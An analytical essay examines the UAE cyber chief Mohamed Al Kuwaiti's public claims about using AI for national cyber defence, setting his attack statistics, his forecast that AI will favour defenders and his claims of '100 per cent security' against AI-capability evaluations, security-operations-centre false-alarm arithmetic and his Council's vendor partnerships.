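# Mohamed Al Kuwaiti on using AI for national cyber defence

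## Who Al Kuwaiti is and the threats he describes

Mohamed Al Kuwaiti is the head of cybersecurity for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and chairs the UAE Cyber Security Council, the federal body that sets and coordinates national cybersecurity policy. He argues that artificial intelligence lets a state spot attacks early and respond at machine speed, and that in time it will favour defenders over attackers. He makes this case mostly in speeches and interviews, which Emirati newspapers and the state news agency, WAM, report. Nearly all the figures in these speeches and interviews come from the government.

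The Cabinet appointed Al Kuwaiti in 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Mohamed Al Kuwaiti*, which says he has "legal authority over all aspects" of securing the nation's cyberspace but cites no law. He began his career as a military attaché at the UAE embassy in Washington. At the Ministry of Interior, he was chief technical analyst and technology chief of its Counter Terrorism Center. He joined the National Electronic Security Authority in 2013. He has a doctorate in computer engineering and network security from George Washington University. He also advises the Supreme Council for National Security, according to Trends Research and Advisory's *H.E Mohammed Hamad Al Kuwaiti*. His counterterrorism background may help explain how often the word "terrorist" appears in the Council's announcements.

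### The Council and its strategy

In 2021 the UAE told the UN Security Council that it was using the Cyber Security Council to develop a national strategy and an incident response plan, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Renews Commitment to Strengthening Cyber Security*. The Cyber Security Council's role has since grown. In an interview with Ng (2025), *How the UAE proactively protects its digital economy*, Al Kuwaiti said the council contributes to cybersecurity law, runs a shared platform through which government entities coordinate, trains people, and forms partnerships with companies and other countries.

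The current strategy runs from 2025 to 2031. Al Kuwaiti told Ng that its five pillars are governance, protection, innovation, "establishing and building", and partnership. These roughly mean clear rules for the sector, a secure digital environment, fast but safe adoption of new technology, stronger national capabilities, and cooperation at home and abroad.

By November 2026 he was wording the list differently. At a media forum in Ajman he named governance and legislation, readiness for emerging technologies, sovereign technology, partnerships, and investment in people, according to Al Bayan's *Mohamed Al Kuwaiti* (2026). He kept governance and partnership, but "building" became people and, in Al Bayan's longer report of the same session, national industries as well. Most importantly, he dropped innovation and added sovereign technology, meaning technology under the state's own control. It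 would be a mistake to read too much into this, because he may just phrase the list afresh each time. Two months earlier he had given yet another version, with "policy" and "the mission" among the five, in the keynote that Iqbal covered in *UAE's first line of cyber defence is 'the community,' says Al Kuwaiti*.

### Operations centres, alerts and agents

Al Kuwaiti often mentions security operations centres (SOCs) in his speeches. A SOC is a team, together with its systems, that watches networks around the clock, investigates suspicious activity and responds to attacks. The UAE government runs one for FedNet, the network that federal bodies share. Software there collects records of network activity, such as logins, file transfers and connections to outside addresses.

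Such software raises an alert when a record matches a known attack pattern or looks odd. An alert only signals a possible attack, since an employee logging in from a hotel abroad can trigger one, as can a thief using that employee's password. Someone has to work out which it is, and SOC staff spend much of their day sorting alerts by urgency (triage). The UAE also has a national SOC, which collects alerts from many other centres.

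An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools. Both defenders and attackers can use agents. An ordinary chatbot asked about the hotel login will explain what to check, whereas an agent can search the records itself, look up the address, compare the login with the employee's past behaviour, write up a finding and, if its operators allow it, lock the account.

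### Crime, terrorism and war

Al Kuwaiti said in an April 2025 interview, "Our main focus is cyber crime, cyber terrorism and cyber warfare" (Combs, 2025, *UAE can become exporter of cyber security talent, senior official says*). He has kept to these three categories since.

In Al Bayan's account of the November 2026 session, Al Kuwaiti's category of cybercrime covers extortion, fraud and impersonation, but also rumours and deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio made with AI). Cyberwarfare includes "hybrid" campaigns that use media and storytelling to confuse the public. The remaining category consists of extremist content and attempts to weaken national loyalty, which is at least part of what he means by cyberterrorism. *Al Kuwaiti: We Repelled 640,000 Attacks in One Day* (Khalil, 2026) reports that he told a Dubai audience in September 2026 that paralysed systems can recover, and that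 the graver danger is cyberterrorism that works on people's minds, values and loyalty.

Yet the Council also uses "cyberterrorism" for ordinary hacking. In January 2025 it blamed "cyberterrorist groups" in 14 countries for more than 200,000 attacks a day, according to Aletihad's *Cyber Security announces countering 200,000 cyberattacks daily from terrorist groups* (2025). Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone whether an Emirati announcement is about someone breaking into a power company or posting a video.

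Telling crime from war usually requires knowing who attacked and why. In September 2026 Al Bayan reported Al Kuwaiti saying that AI has made it hard, in some attacks, to tell whether a state, an organisation, an individual or even a community is responsible. This is in some tension with the Council's January 2025 claim to have tracked and identified every group behind those 200,000 daily attacks.

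### The daily attack counts

Al Kuwaiti's most quoted figures are his counts of attacks per day, which have grown about sixteenfold since 2023, though unevenly.

Al Kuwaiti was already citing more than 50,000 attacks a day in 2023, in Al Jundi's *UAE deters up to 50,000 cyberattacks per day* (2023). On 17 February 2025 he again told WAM that attacks on key sectors exceeded 50,000 a day, as printed in Aletihad's *50,000 electronic attacks countered daily by UAE Cybersecurity Council* (2025). But the Council had given its figure of 200,000 only four weeks earlier. Attacks probably didn't fall by three quarters in a month. More likely, the two numbers measured different things or one was out of date.

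In October 2025 the figure was nearly 150,000 attacks a day, and Al Kuwaiti said it could more than double in times of tension, according to Ata's *UAE faces nearly 150,000 cyberattacks everyday*. In February 2026 he gave a range of 90,000 to 200,000. War broke out between the United States and Iran on 28 February. By 1 April he put the figure at about 600,000, up from 200,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran ‘weaponises ChatGPT’ as cyberattacks on UAE triple to 600,000* (2026). On 12 May WAM reported more than 800,000, in a story Aletihad published as *UAE Cyber Security Council, CPX launch ‘UAE Cyber Factory’* (2026).

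The figure of 800,000 attacks is almost certainly a daily one, although Iqbal's report of the September 2026 keynote has the UAE facing 800,000 attacks "during the on-going regional crisis", which reads like a total for the whole war. WAM's wording in May was "800,000 daily cyberattacks", and the earlier Gulf News story that Iqbal links to has "daily" in its web address. Also in May, Al Kuwaiti told the radio station Dubai Eye 103.8 that attacks had averaged 600,000 to 800,000 a day since 28 February. In The National's *Iran's IRGC behind 'many' cyber attacks on UAE, says security chief* (2026), he counted 640,000 attacks on a single Tuesday in September. At his stated average, the total by mid-September would be between 120 and 160 million, more than a hundred times the figure in Iqbal's report.

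### What the counts can measure

The bigger question is what counts as one attack. Al Kuwaiti's examples in January 2024 ranged from phishing emails and port scans to ransomware, according to Dark Reading's *UAE Government Cyber Chief* (2024). A port scan is an automatic check of which services on a machine respond to outside connections. Programs run these scans across the whole internet all day, and a single program can probe thousands of machines in minutes. Al Kuwaiti didn't explain in his longer interviews of 2025 and 2026 whether the Council logs that as one attack or thousands. The 2024 figure also covered only the public sector (he guessed that the private sector faced two or three times as many attacks), while later figures refer to "strategic sectors" or the whole country.

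If the Council counts the same way every month, a jump from 200,000 to 600,000 in the first weeks of a war is still decent evidence that hostile activity rose, though some of the growth could come from connecting more networks to the monitoring system. The count doesn't show how dangerous the attacks were or how many people were behind them, and it excludes attacks that nobody detected.

On 18 February 2026 Al Kuwaiti told WAM that 128 "confirmed cyber threat incidents" had hit entities in the UAE since the start of the year (Aletihad, *71.4% of cyber threats targeting UAE state-sponsored*, 2026). His percentages work out to 49 website defacements, 33 data leaks, 17 data breaches, 13 cases of initial access (an intruder getting a first foothold), 10 ransomware attacks and 6 denial-of-service attacks. In the same interview he said that all of the 90,000 to 200,000 daily attempts "are proactively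 thwarted" with no effect on data security. These statements can both be true only if "incidents" are counted separately from "attempts", because a data breach is by definition not a thwarted attempt.

The headline percentage in that story is a share of hacking groups. The Council considers 15 of the 21 groups it tracks most closely to be state-sponsored, but the figure doesn't measure what share of attacks those 15 carried out.

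The American security company NetScout counts only distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. It recorded 3,477 attempts against the UAE in the first half of 2025, lasting 27 minutes on average, according to The National (2025). That is about 19 a day, while Emirati officials were citing 50,000 or 200,000 attacks of all kinds. NetScout evidently counts each episode as one attack, however many machines take part. It counted 10,303 in the second half of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE DDoS attacks triple in H2 2025* (2026). At that pace the UAE would have seen about 2,700 DDoS attacks in the first seven weeks of 2026, a period for which the Council lists six confirmed incidents.

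Even for one well-defined type of attack, the number depends almost entirely on who is counting and what they include. Nor can these numbers be used to calculate a success rate for the attackers or the defence, because incidents don't match recorded attempts one to one. One break-in may follow hundreds of logged probes, or a single stolen password that no sensor flagged, and a defaced website may never have appeared among the attempts. Dividing the 128 incidents by the millions of attempts over the same seven weeks would therefore give a meaningless figure of about one success in every 34,000 to 77,000 attacks.

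### The attacks he says the UAE stopped

On 21 February 2026, a week before the war, the Council announced that the country had foiled "organised cyber attacks of a terrorist nature" against its digital infrastructure and vital sectors. The attackers had tried to get into networks, plant ransomware and phish users of national platforms, according to Aletihad's *UAE Cybersecurity Council announces systematic terrorist cyberattacks targeting vital sectors thwarted* (2026). They had also used AI to develop "sophisticated offensive tools".

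The Council gave few of the details needed to judge this claim. According to Claims Journal's *UAE Says It Foiled a Wave of Cyberattacks on Vital Sectors* (2026), the Council didn't give the number or dates of the attacks or identify the groups. It also didn't name a target, describe any of the AI-built tools, or explain how its analysts knew that AI was involved. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the Council did not respond to requests for comment.

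Fortune (2026) reported in July that Help AG, the security arm of the Emirati telecoms operator e&, had found that AI was helping attackers scout targets faster and change methods mid-attack. Help AG sells protection against such attacks, but the finding is not surprising. The Council's announcement is not enough to establish whether AI made any difference in the February attacks.

A September 2026 case is more informative because Al Kuwaiti described an attack that partly worked. Khalil (2026) reports in *A Hacker Calls the Head of "Cybersecurity" and Demands $5 Million* that a hacker broke into a private company that supports a government sector and reached its systems and data. The next day, Khalil reported Al Kuwaiti as saying that the defence dealt with the attack with complete efficiency and protected the data. The two accounts may both be right if the hacker got in but defenders caught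 him before he could destroy anything. This would be one attack in a daily count of 640,000, but it matters more than most of the others put together.

Al Kuwaiti gave his fullest account of attacks on critical infrastructure in November 2026. He said, as Ali reports in *UAE uncovers 40 terrorist groups as hackers target homes and critical infrastructure*, that attackers had tried to plant wipers, malware that permanently erases data, in electricity and water networks, desalination plants, schools and hospitals. After those attempts failed, Al Kuwaiti said, they turned to individuals, hacking cameras in homes, farms and cars and posting the footage to cause alarm. He blamed Iran in particular, along with networks linked to its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The wiper threat has some documentary support. In April, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Wiper Malware Campaign Targeting Multiple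 Sectors* (2026) warned of such a campaign across the region and acknowledged that it had already affected some organisations.

He also said that the UAE had traced more than 40 terrorist organisations, in a network spanning more than 20 countries. He had given similar figures before, though on 1 April he spoke of more than 40 "groups and sympathisers" rather than terrorist organisations. In the spring, The Filipino Times' *UAE faces 800,000 daily cyberattacks amid rising ai-driven threats* reported that he cited over 40 organisations and around 20 countries that were targeting the UAE. Ali reports that the groups operate across those countries, while Al Bayan reports that the threats extend to them.

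The newest threat in Al Kuwaiti's November account was AI agents. He said attackers had tried to use them to infiltrate institutions, some under fabricated identities that made the attacks harder to trace. He didn't name an institution or describe a case.

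## His argument that AI will help defenders more than attackers

Al Kuwaiti gave his clearest forecast about AI at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington on 10 September 2025. He said that in five years AI would help cybersecurity workers more than it helped criminals, according to Combs in *AI will help cybersecurity experts more than criminals, senior UAE official says*.

Alexei Bulazel, the senior director for cyber at the US National Security Council, had expressed the same view a month earlier. He told a hacker convention that he "very strongly" believed AI would favour defenders, according to Nextgov's *In pitch to hacker community, Trump’s NSC cyber lead says AI key* (2025).

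### The steps of the argument

The reported speech consists of a forecast, a hope and an example, and he never set out a full argument. Combined with his later remarks, it runs roughly like this:

1. Attackers already use AI.
2. AI can find patterns in far more data than people could ever read.
3. AI can therefore give early warning, which moves defence from reacting to attacks towards preventing them.
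4. Defenders gain more from this than attackers gain from their own AI.
5. So within five years AI will help defenders more than criminals.

Al Kuwaiti said in Washington that AI will help defenders more than attackers. He also made the claim about early warning there, calling it the place "where I have great hope in AI". He has said many times since that attackers use AI. He made part of the point about patterns in October 2026, when, Al Bayan reported, he told WAM that AI can analyse money transfers, invoices and transactions, tell normal activity from abnormal, and let auditors watch continuously instead of checking at set times. This report adds the comparison with what people could read, which hardly anyone would dispute.

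Another added premise is that defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. The conclusion depends on it, because everything else on the list could be true while attackers pulled further ahead. Combs reports no reason for this premise, or for why the change should take five years rather than two or fifteen. He does report the condition that the sector use AI properly.

Attackers are known to use AI. In a podcast that Khaleej Times covered in April 2026, Al Kuwaiti said hackers were using ChatGPT and WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, to write malicious code and find weaknesses. He added that the use of AI in cyber warfare had been "previously non-existent". This is hard to reconcile with a 2025 report by his own Council and the Emirati security company CPX, which described a rise in AI-driven phishing and misinformation, according to MEA Tech Watch's *‘AI Is the New Oil’*. He may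 have meant only warfare between states.

The claim about patterns is right for some tasks, such as detecting bank fraud, because banks have millions of past transfers to learn from and fraudsters repeat themselves. A careful intruder is harder to find, because someone who logs in with a stolen password at the usual hour and opens the usual files produces records that look normal, however much data the software analyses.

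### What "before they happen" can mean

Al Kuwaiti said at Billington that early warning systems will let defenders detect attacks "before they happen". This could mean noticing that someone is preparing an attack, catching an intruder before they do damage, or forecasting an attack that nobody has begun.

Attackers often leave traces as they prepare. They register web addresses that resemble a bank's, scan networks for weak points and shop for stolen passwords. Al Kuwaiti says the groups targeting the UAE buy, sell and rent hacking tools on the dark web. AI can read a lot of this material in many languages and match it to likely victims, and the Council can pass on what it learns through the threat bulletins it already sends, more than 200 a day. But an attacker who writes malware on a private machine and launches it from a new address leaves almost no traces for defenders to find.

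AI has most to offer in catching intruders before they do damage. In a serious attack, the intruder gets in, maps the network, gains wider access and perhaps finds the backups before encrypting or erasing anything. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In a real network, each step is a chance to catch the intruder. Al Kuwaiti's more careful wording in October 2026 fits this case best: he said that monitoring systems detect possible attacks before they affect institutions and society. Such an attack has already happened in the ordinary sense, but the defenders have prevented the harm.

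An attack that nobody has begun leaves no traces, but defenders can still make general forecasts. In October 2025, Al Kuwaiti warned that daily attacks could more than double in times of tension, and by his own count they roughly tripled once the war started. But that forecast didn't require AI, and a water company couldn't have used it to work out which night to expect an attack or which machine to fix. Attackers are also harder to predict than storms because they can change their plans when they see a defence improve.

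The UAE has an AI platform called the "Cyber Crystal Ball", which Rahman and Subramoney (2026) describe in *UAE Trends and Developments* as a system for sharing threat intelligence with partners, not for forecasting.

The only example Combs reports from the speech is a zero-day attack, which uses a flaw that has no fix yet. Defenders stopped it before it did any damage, but Al Kuwaiti said the first warning was a call from a partner. As told, the story is evidence for having good partners, though he may have had AI successes in mind that he couldn't discuss.

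### "100 per cent security"

Al Kuwaiti went further in the same speech, saying that "there is 100 per cent security" as long as people choose the right design and the right AI.

This is not credible as a claim about a whole country, but a much narrower version is true. Using a method called formal verification, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program is free of an entire class of flaw. One such class is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and an attacker uses the spillover to take control. A proof can establish that the program never writes past the end of the block, whatever input it receives, whereas testing can only try some inputs. Formal verification has traditionally been slow, expert work, and AI could make it far cheaper. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science,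 list it in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) among the defences that AI could keep running continuously.

"The right design" and "the right AI" could fairly describe that approach, though nothing Combs quotes mentions proofs. A proof covers only the property that engineers thought to specify, in the program they checked, and it assumes that the hardware works. The system can still have other kinds of flaws.

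Attackers can also succeed without exploiting a flaw in the software. If a thief logs in with an employee's real password, or an employee approves a fraudulent payment, the software is working as designed. A trusted supplier that has been hacked can send out an update containing malware, and its customers will install it.

Al Kuwaiti himself listed phishing among the most common threats in August 2026 and warned about zero-day attacks and attacks on digital supply chains, according to Ata, in *600,000 attacks a day*. The day before the Billington speech, he told The National that people "need to think twice" before they open an email or click a link (Ghanem, 2025, *People are first line of defence against cyber attacks*). His advice implies that the system's security depends on everyone being careful, so it is not 100 per cent secure.

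Adding AI makes a guarantee harder to give. The National Academies point out that generative AI systems lack clear behavioural guarantees. Agents connected to a network also give attackers a new target.

In April 2026 he dropped the conditions and told an audience, "Our cyber space is 100 per cent secure." According to the same Khaleej Times report, he also said that some sectors, particularly financial services, had recovered within 24 hours. Six weeks earlier, the Council had counted 128 confirmed incidents since the start of the year. Taken literally, his claim of complete security is false. He may have meant that essential services kept running, which would be a real achievement in wartime but not the same as complete security.

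### What the models of 2026 can do

Much more capable models appeared in the year after the Billington speech, and researchers have measured how well they attack computer systems. AISI estimates how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

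In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

Over five years, doubling every eight months multiplies the time horizon by about 180, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 7,000. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and neither number is reliable enough to plan around. But any forecast of how AI will affect the balance between attackers and defenders in 2030 relies on a guess about the doubling rate, and AISI's own estimate of that rate changed by 40% in three months.

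AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed another simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside. The results therefore don't test Al Kuwaiti's argument, which is about attacks on networks that someone is monitoring. AISI says it is adding active defences to its tests.

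In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw in software from exploiting it. Exploitation means working out how to use a known flaw to crash a program or take it over. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

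The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the companies may simply have searched much harder. In curl, heavily audited free software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

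This pattern seems to count against Al Kuwaiti's forecast. An attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender can fix a flaw without exploiting it, so a jump in exploitation alone should help attackers more. But defenders also benefit, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and shows how serious it is. They waste less time on false alarms and know what to fix first.

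Only one of Epoch AI's benchmarks explicitly tests defence. It has models read reports about threats and write rules for detecting them. Public measurements therefore cover attack far better than defence, and AI may be helping defenders in ways that few people have tried to measure.

### Who gains from the same skill

Bulazel argued that AI would help defenders because someone could give a model a router's source code and have it find all the vulnerabilities and write the patches, without a team of elite hackers. An attacker with the same code and model can get the same list of vulnerabilities. The attacker then needs only one router that still has the flaw, while the defender has to patch all of them.

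The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term for a similar reason. AI can easily cut steps from finding flaws, writing exploits and tricking people, but it can't as easily shorten checking alerts, coordinating teams and maintaining software, because that work has to go through large organisations.

Defenders can get a head start if they have the best models first. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. The head start is short, because AISI found that the best open-weight model of June 2026, which anyone could download, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking tasks. The gap had previously been six to ten months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so if that gap held, attackers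 would have had a free equivalent by early November at the latest, though Mythos Preview was such a large jump that catching up may take longer.

A few months is plenty of time for a browser maker that can update its users overnight, but not for a power station or a desalination plant. Control equipment there can run for decades, operators can't easily shut it down to install a patch, and sometimes the manufacturer no longer writes patches. A list of flaws that nobody can fix is more useful to an attacker than to the equipment's owner. Al Kuwaiti says these sectors are among those that attackers target. At a World Economic Forum session in Dubai in October 2025, he urged people to think beyond "conventional old types of legacy systems or even teams", as MEA Tech Watch reported, but this was a general call to innovate, not a plan to replace such systems.

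US National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has described the problem in similar terms. He said at the 2026 Billington summit that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop.

The National Academies make the best case for Al Kuwaiti's forecast. They think AI may favour defenders in the long run because defenders can see their own systems. A model with a complete, constantly updated picture of a network can look for flaws, patch them and watch for intruders all at once, and an outsider would struggle to get the same picture. Al Kuwaiti doesn't give this reason, but his argument needs it. The National Academies don't say when defenders might gain this advantage, though, and they say it will take investment and new incentives. His five-year forecast seems plausible for organisations that know what is on their networks and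 can fix flaws quickly, but optimistic for everyone else.

### His own warnings in 2026

Al Kuwaiti has sounded more cautious since the war. In August 2026 he said attackers were using AI to make attacks more complex and harder to detect. In October he called AI a double-edged weapon. In November, according to Al Bayan, he said it had played a part in all three of his categories of threat, including in developing attacks, exploiting flaws, and producing rumours and deepfakes. At the GITEX technology show in Dubai in December, he said AI had "turned to be an attacker in some cases" during the crisis. Gokulan's *Beyond AI cyberattacks* reports that he added, "Yet AI is adding great value to us as defenders as well".

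All of this is consistent with the forecast, since AI could help attackers more in 2026 and defenders more in 2030, roughly as the National Academies expect. But in these later remarks he says only that both sides gain, whereas in 2025 he said defenders would gain more.

The August warning is the hardest to reconcile with his argument, which relies on detecting attacks early. If AI makes attacks harder to detect, his forecast depends on whether detection improves faster than concealment. He has not said that it will, or how anyone could tell in September 2030 whether he was right. The daily attack count can't show this, because attackers can make more attempts even while fewer succeed. A better measure would be how long intruders stay inside Emirati networks before anyone notices them.

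## How AI is used in the national operations centre, and which companies take part

The UAE already uses AI tools against hackers, and Al Kuwaiti said at Billington in 2025 that he was happy with the results so far, according to Combs. Much of this work presumably happens in security operations centres (SOCs). The national SOC connects those in key sectors, which share intelligence in real time, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE positions cyber security as pillar of national resilience and digital growth*.

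If a bank's SOC finds a malicious email attachment and reports it, the national SOC can search for the same file elsewhere. It might find the file at two hospitals and a water company that had noticed nothing wrong. In November 2026, Al Kuwaiti said the national centre makes it easier to locate and count attacks, establish their scope and targets, and analyse their patterns, Al Bayan reported. A single bank or hospital could do very little of this alone.

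### Is it one centre or two?

Al Kuwaiti has used more than one name for this centre. In early 2025 he told WAM that a "national security operations center" was fully integrated with the electricity, water, healthcare, energy and banking sectors, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE thwarts over 50,000 cyberattacks daily with advanced security system*. In the November 2026 speech he said all sectors connect to the "National Cybersecurity Centre".

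These are probably the same body, since both are described as connecting the country's main sectors and detecting attacks on them. But the second name could refer to a larger organisation that contains the SOC. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, does much more than monitor networks.

Two months before the speech, Al Bayan reported that the Council's "National Cyber Security Operations Centre" project had won a "future readiness" mark. The word "project" may mean that the Council is still building or expanding the centre.

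For the GITEX show in December 2026, the Council announced a "command centre" display with more than nine attack scenarios. According to Al Bayan, it shows visitors how staff follow an incident, work out which systems it affects, decide what to deal with first and coordinate everyone using a shared view of the situation. Although only a demonstration, it gives a better idea of the daily work than most of Al Kuwaiti's speeches do. The Council put AI on its other stand, among the capabilities it is still developing.

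### From detection to deterrence

Al Kuwaiti said in November that the Council relies on AI for proactive detection, neutralisation, response and deterrence. He didn't explain what the software does at each step, so what follows describes how such systems generally work.

AI helps detection most by spotting unusual behaviour, because it can combine signs that mean little separately, such as a login at 3 a.m., a new administrator account and a large upload.

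Neutralisation probably means stopping the attack from spreading. Software can block an internet address, lock an account or cut a laptop off from the network within seconds, without AI. The hard part is deciding when to do so, and AI can help with that decision or make it alone.

Response then covers the slower work of finding out how the intruder got in, checking other machines, removing the malware and restoring what it damaged. An AI agent can search the logs and draft a timeline in minutes, but rebuilding a hospital's systems still takes people and time. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Cyber Incident Response Framework* gives recovery its own stage, followed by learning from the incident, whereas Al Kuwaiti's list has deterrence instead.

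Software can contribute least to deterrence, or persuading attackers that they will fail or face consequences. It can help analysts identify attackers by comparing malware and servers with those from earlier attacks. According to Ali, Al Kuwaiti said the national system had let specialists trace where attacks came from and who was behind them. But he also said Iran-linked networks had kept operating despite internet disruptions in Iran, so exposing them evidently hasn't deterred them.

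The UAE has not disclosed which models the national SOC uses, what data they were trained on, how often they are wrong, or which actions they take without human approval. Some of this secrecy makes sense, because an attacker who knew exactly what triggers an alert could avoid triggering it. Publishing an overall error rate would reveal much less to attackers.

### The auditing example

Al Kuwaiti's clearest example of what AI can detect comes from financial auditing. In October 2026, he said that spotting abnormal transfers and invoices helps to reveal fraud, money laundering and organised crime, according to Al Bayan. This method is called anomaly detection.

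A ministry might receive a cleaning bill every month, always for between 9,000 and 11,000 dirhams and payable to the same account. The software learns this pattern from past invoices and scores each new one by how far it departs from the pattern. A bill for 10,400 dirhams gets a low score, but one for 48,000, payable to an account the ministry has never used, gets a high score, and the software flags it for an auditor to check. A high score doesn't prove fraud, because the cleaners may have changed banks and done a big job after a flood.

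An annual audit might find the same bill eleven months later, or miss it if the auditors check only a sample. A continuous check can hold the payment before the money leaves, which is why Al Kuwaiti wants to move away from audits at fixed times.

The same method works on networks. If a server that normally sends two gigabytes to a backup site every night sends 200 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, someone should investigate.

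Anomaly detection has well-known weaknesses. If fraud was already happening while the software was learning, the software treats it as normal. A patient thief can also raise the cleaning bill by 2% a month, which doubles it in three years without any single bill standing out. In the first weeks of a war, ministries buy emergency supplies and staff log in from new places, so the software raises many alarms just when analysts are busiest.

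### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. In an invented example, the national SOC receives 1,000,000 alerts in a day, and 3 of them are real intrusions. The AI system that sorts the alerts catches nearly all real intrusions, including all 3 that day, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other alerts, or about 10,000.

One per cent of 999,997 is about 10,000, so the analysts receive roughly 10,003 flagged alerts, of which 3 are real, or about one in 3,300. Almost all the flagged alerts are false even though the system has judged 99% of all alerts correctly. If checking each flagged alert takes ten minutes, the SOC needs more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts every day to check them all.

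Suppose the system automatically locks the account or disconnects the machine behind every alert it flags. Each day it would stop 3 intruders but also disrupt about 10,000 legitimate users and machines. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about 3 alerts in a million, an error rate more than 3,000 times lower than in this example.

Responses can still be automated, but the action has to suit the harm a mistake could do. Asking 10,000 people to confirm their identity again is a nuisance, while disconnecting a controller at a desalination plant could interrupt the water supply. An attacker who knew that the system disconnects anything suspicious could also fake suspicious activity to cause it to shut the plant down.

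If a second check uses different evidence and also wrongly flags 1% of what it examines, the 10,000 false alarms fall to 100, which a few people can review in one shift. This is a strong argument for using AI agents in a SOC, because gathering that extra evidence takes up much of an analyst's day. But the two checks have to make different mistakes, and both may well wrongly flag an employee who logs in from abroad, at night, on a new laptop.

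Sorting alerts well often matters more than reacting instantly. According to Hancock (2026) in *From missiles to malware*, Help AG found that attackers using AI completed attacks 65% faster in the first quarter of 2026 than before, and that some did damage less than 40 hours after first getting in. Forty hours is plenty of time for a person to check about 100 alerts, but not 10,000. When malware spreads by itself in minutes, the defence may have to act before a person can check, even if that disrupts a few innocent users.

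### What the companies supply

Al Kuwaiti promotes partnerships with technology companies, and the Council has announced many of them. Several are based on memorandums of understanding, which usually record what the parties intend to do without obliging anyone to buy or install anything. Announcing one is good evidence that the two sides reached an agreement, but it isn't evidence that the national SOC uses the company's software or that the software works.

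Cyble, a cybersecurity company that monitors criminal forums and the dark web, signed a memorandum with the Council in September 2026. *Cyble and Cyber Security Council of UAE Sign MOU* (2026) is a press release that Business Standard published with a note that none of its journalists had worked on it. According to the release, Cyble's AI platform, Cyble Vision, will "play a central role", and the company will focus on early warning and threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, with what tools and through which flaws. Cyble's chief executive called the agreement "potentially a gateway" to the UAE's government and critical infrastructure, which suggests that the company hopes to win customers there but does not yet have them.

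Group-IB, which investigates digital crime, announced a "strategic partnership" with the Council at the GISEC trade show in Dubai the same month, according to TradeArabia's *Group-IB and UAE Cyber Security Council tie up* (2026). The announcement uses "predictive" to describe the company's technologies in general, not anything it has installed in the UAE.

Veeam is best known for backup software, which would be useful against the wipers Al Kuwaiti warns about. But its agreement with the UAE Cybersecurity Council is a framework for training, technical exercises and research, according to Telecompaper's *UAE Cybersecurity Council partners with Veeam to boost national cyber resilience*. The two sides plan workshops and expert exchanges to help organisations deal with incidents.

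In April 2025 the UAE announced a Cyber Security Centre of Excellence with Google's support, as Combs mentions. In October 2026 the Council and the technology company SCC Middle East announced plans for another centre of excellence. Al Bayan reported that it would train people, support start-ups, test UAE-developed technology under realistic conditions and then help sell it abroad. Testing may be the most valuable part, since SCC Middle East's chief executive said the difficulty lies in choosing the right technology and proving that it suits the job.

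The Council also planned to sign further memoranda at GITEX, covering areas such as cyber defence, research and testing.

### The call from a partner

Al Kuwaiti's best example of partnership is a zero-day attack he described in his Billington speech. The first warning came from a partner that was not a government, and he credited "good partnerships in technology". Combs doesn't identify the partner or the target in the report, or say whether AI played any part.

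A company noticed first, which isn't surprising. No one has a pattern to match against a zero-day attack, so the first sign is often strange behaviour on a customer's machine. A large security or software company may have customers in a hundred countries and see the same behaviour in several of them within hours. The national SOC monitors mainly the UAE, so if the attackers start elsewhere, the company has a head start that better software in Abu Dhabi can't make up.

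In September 2026 Al Kuwaiti said that government agencies, companies and international allies had shared threat intelligence in real time during the war, according to Iqbal.

### Foreign suppliers and sovereign technology

By November 2026 Al Kuwaiti was listing sovereign technology among the pillars of the UAE's strategy. Yet Google, Cyble and Veeam are American companies, and Group-IB has its headquarters in Singapore. A foreign supplier can raise its prices, lose interest or stop work on its government's orders. Its staff may also be able to see a SOC's records, which are very sensitive because they show where a country's defences are weak.

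The war showed that data centres are also at risk of physical attack. In early March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Hancock reports that all three went offline, disrupting banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Gulf governments are now prioritising "sovereign cloud" computing, which keeps data and equipment within one country's legal jurisdiction.

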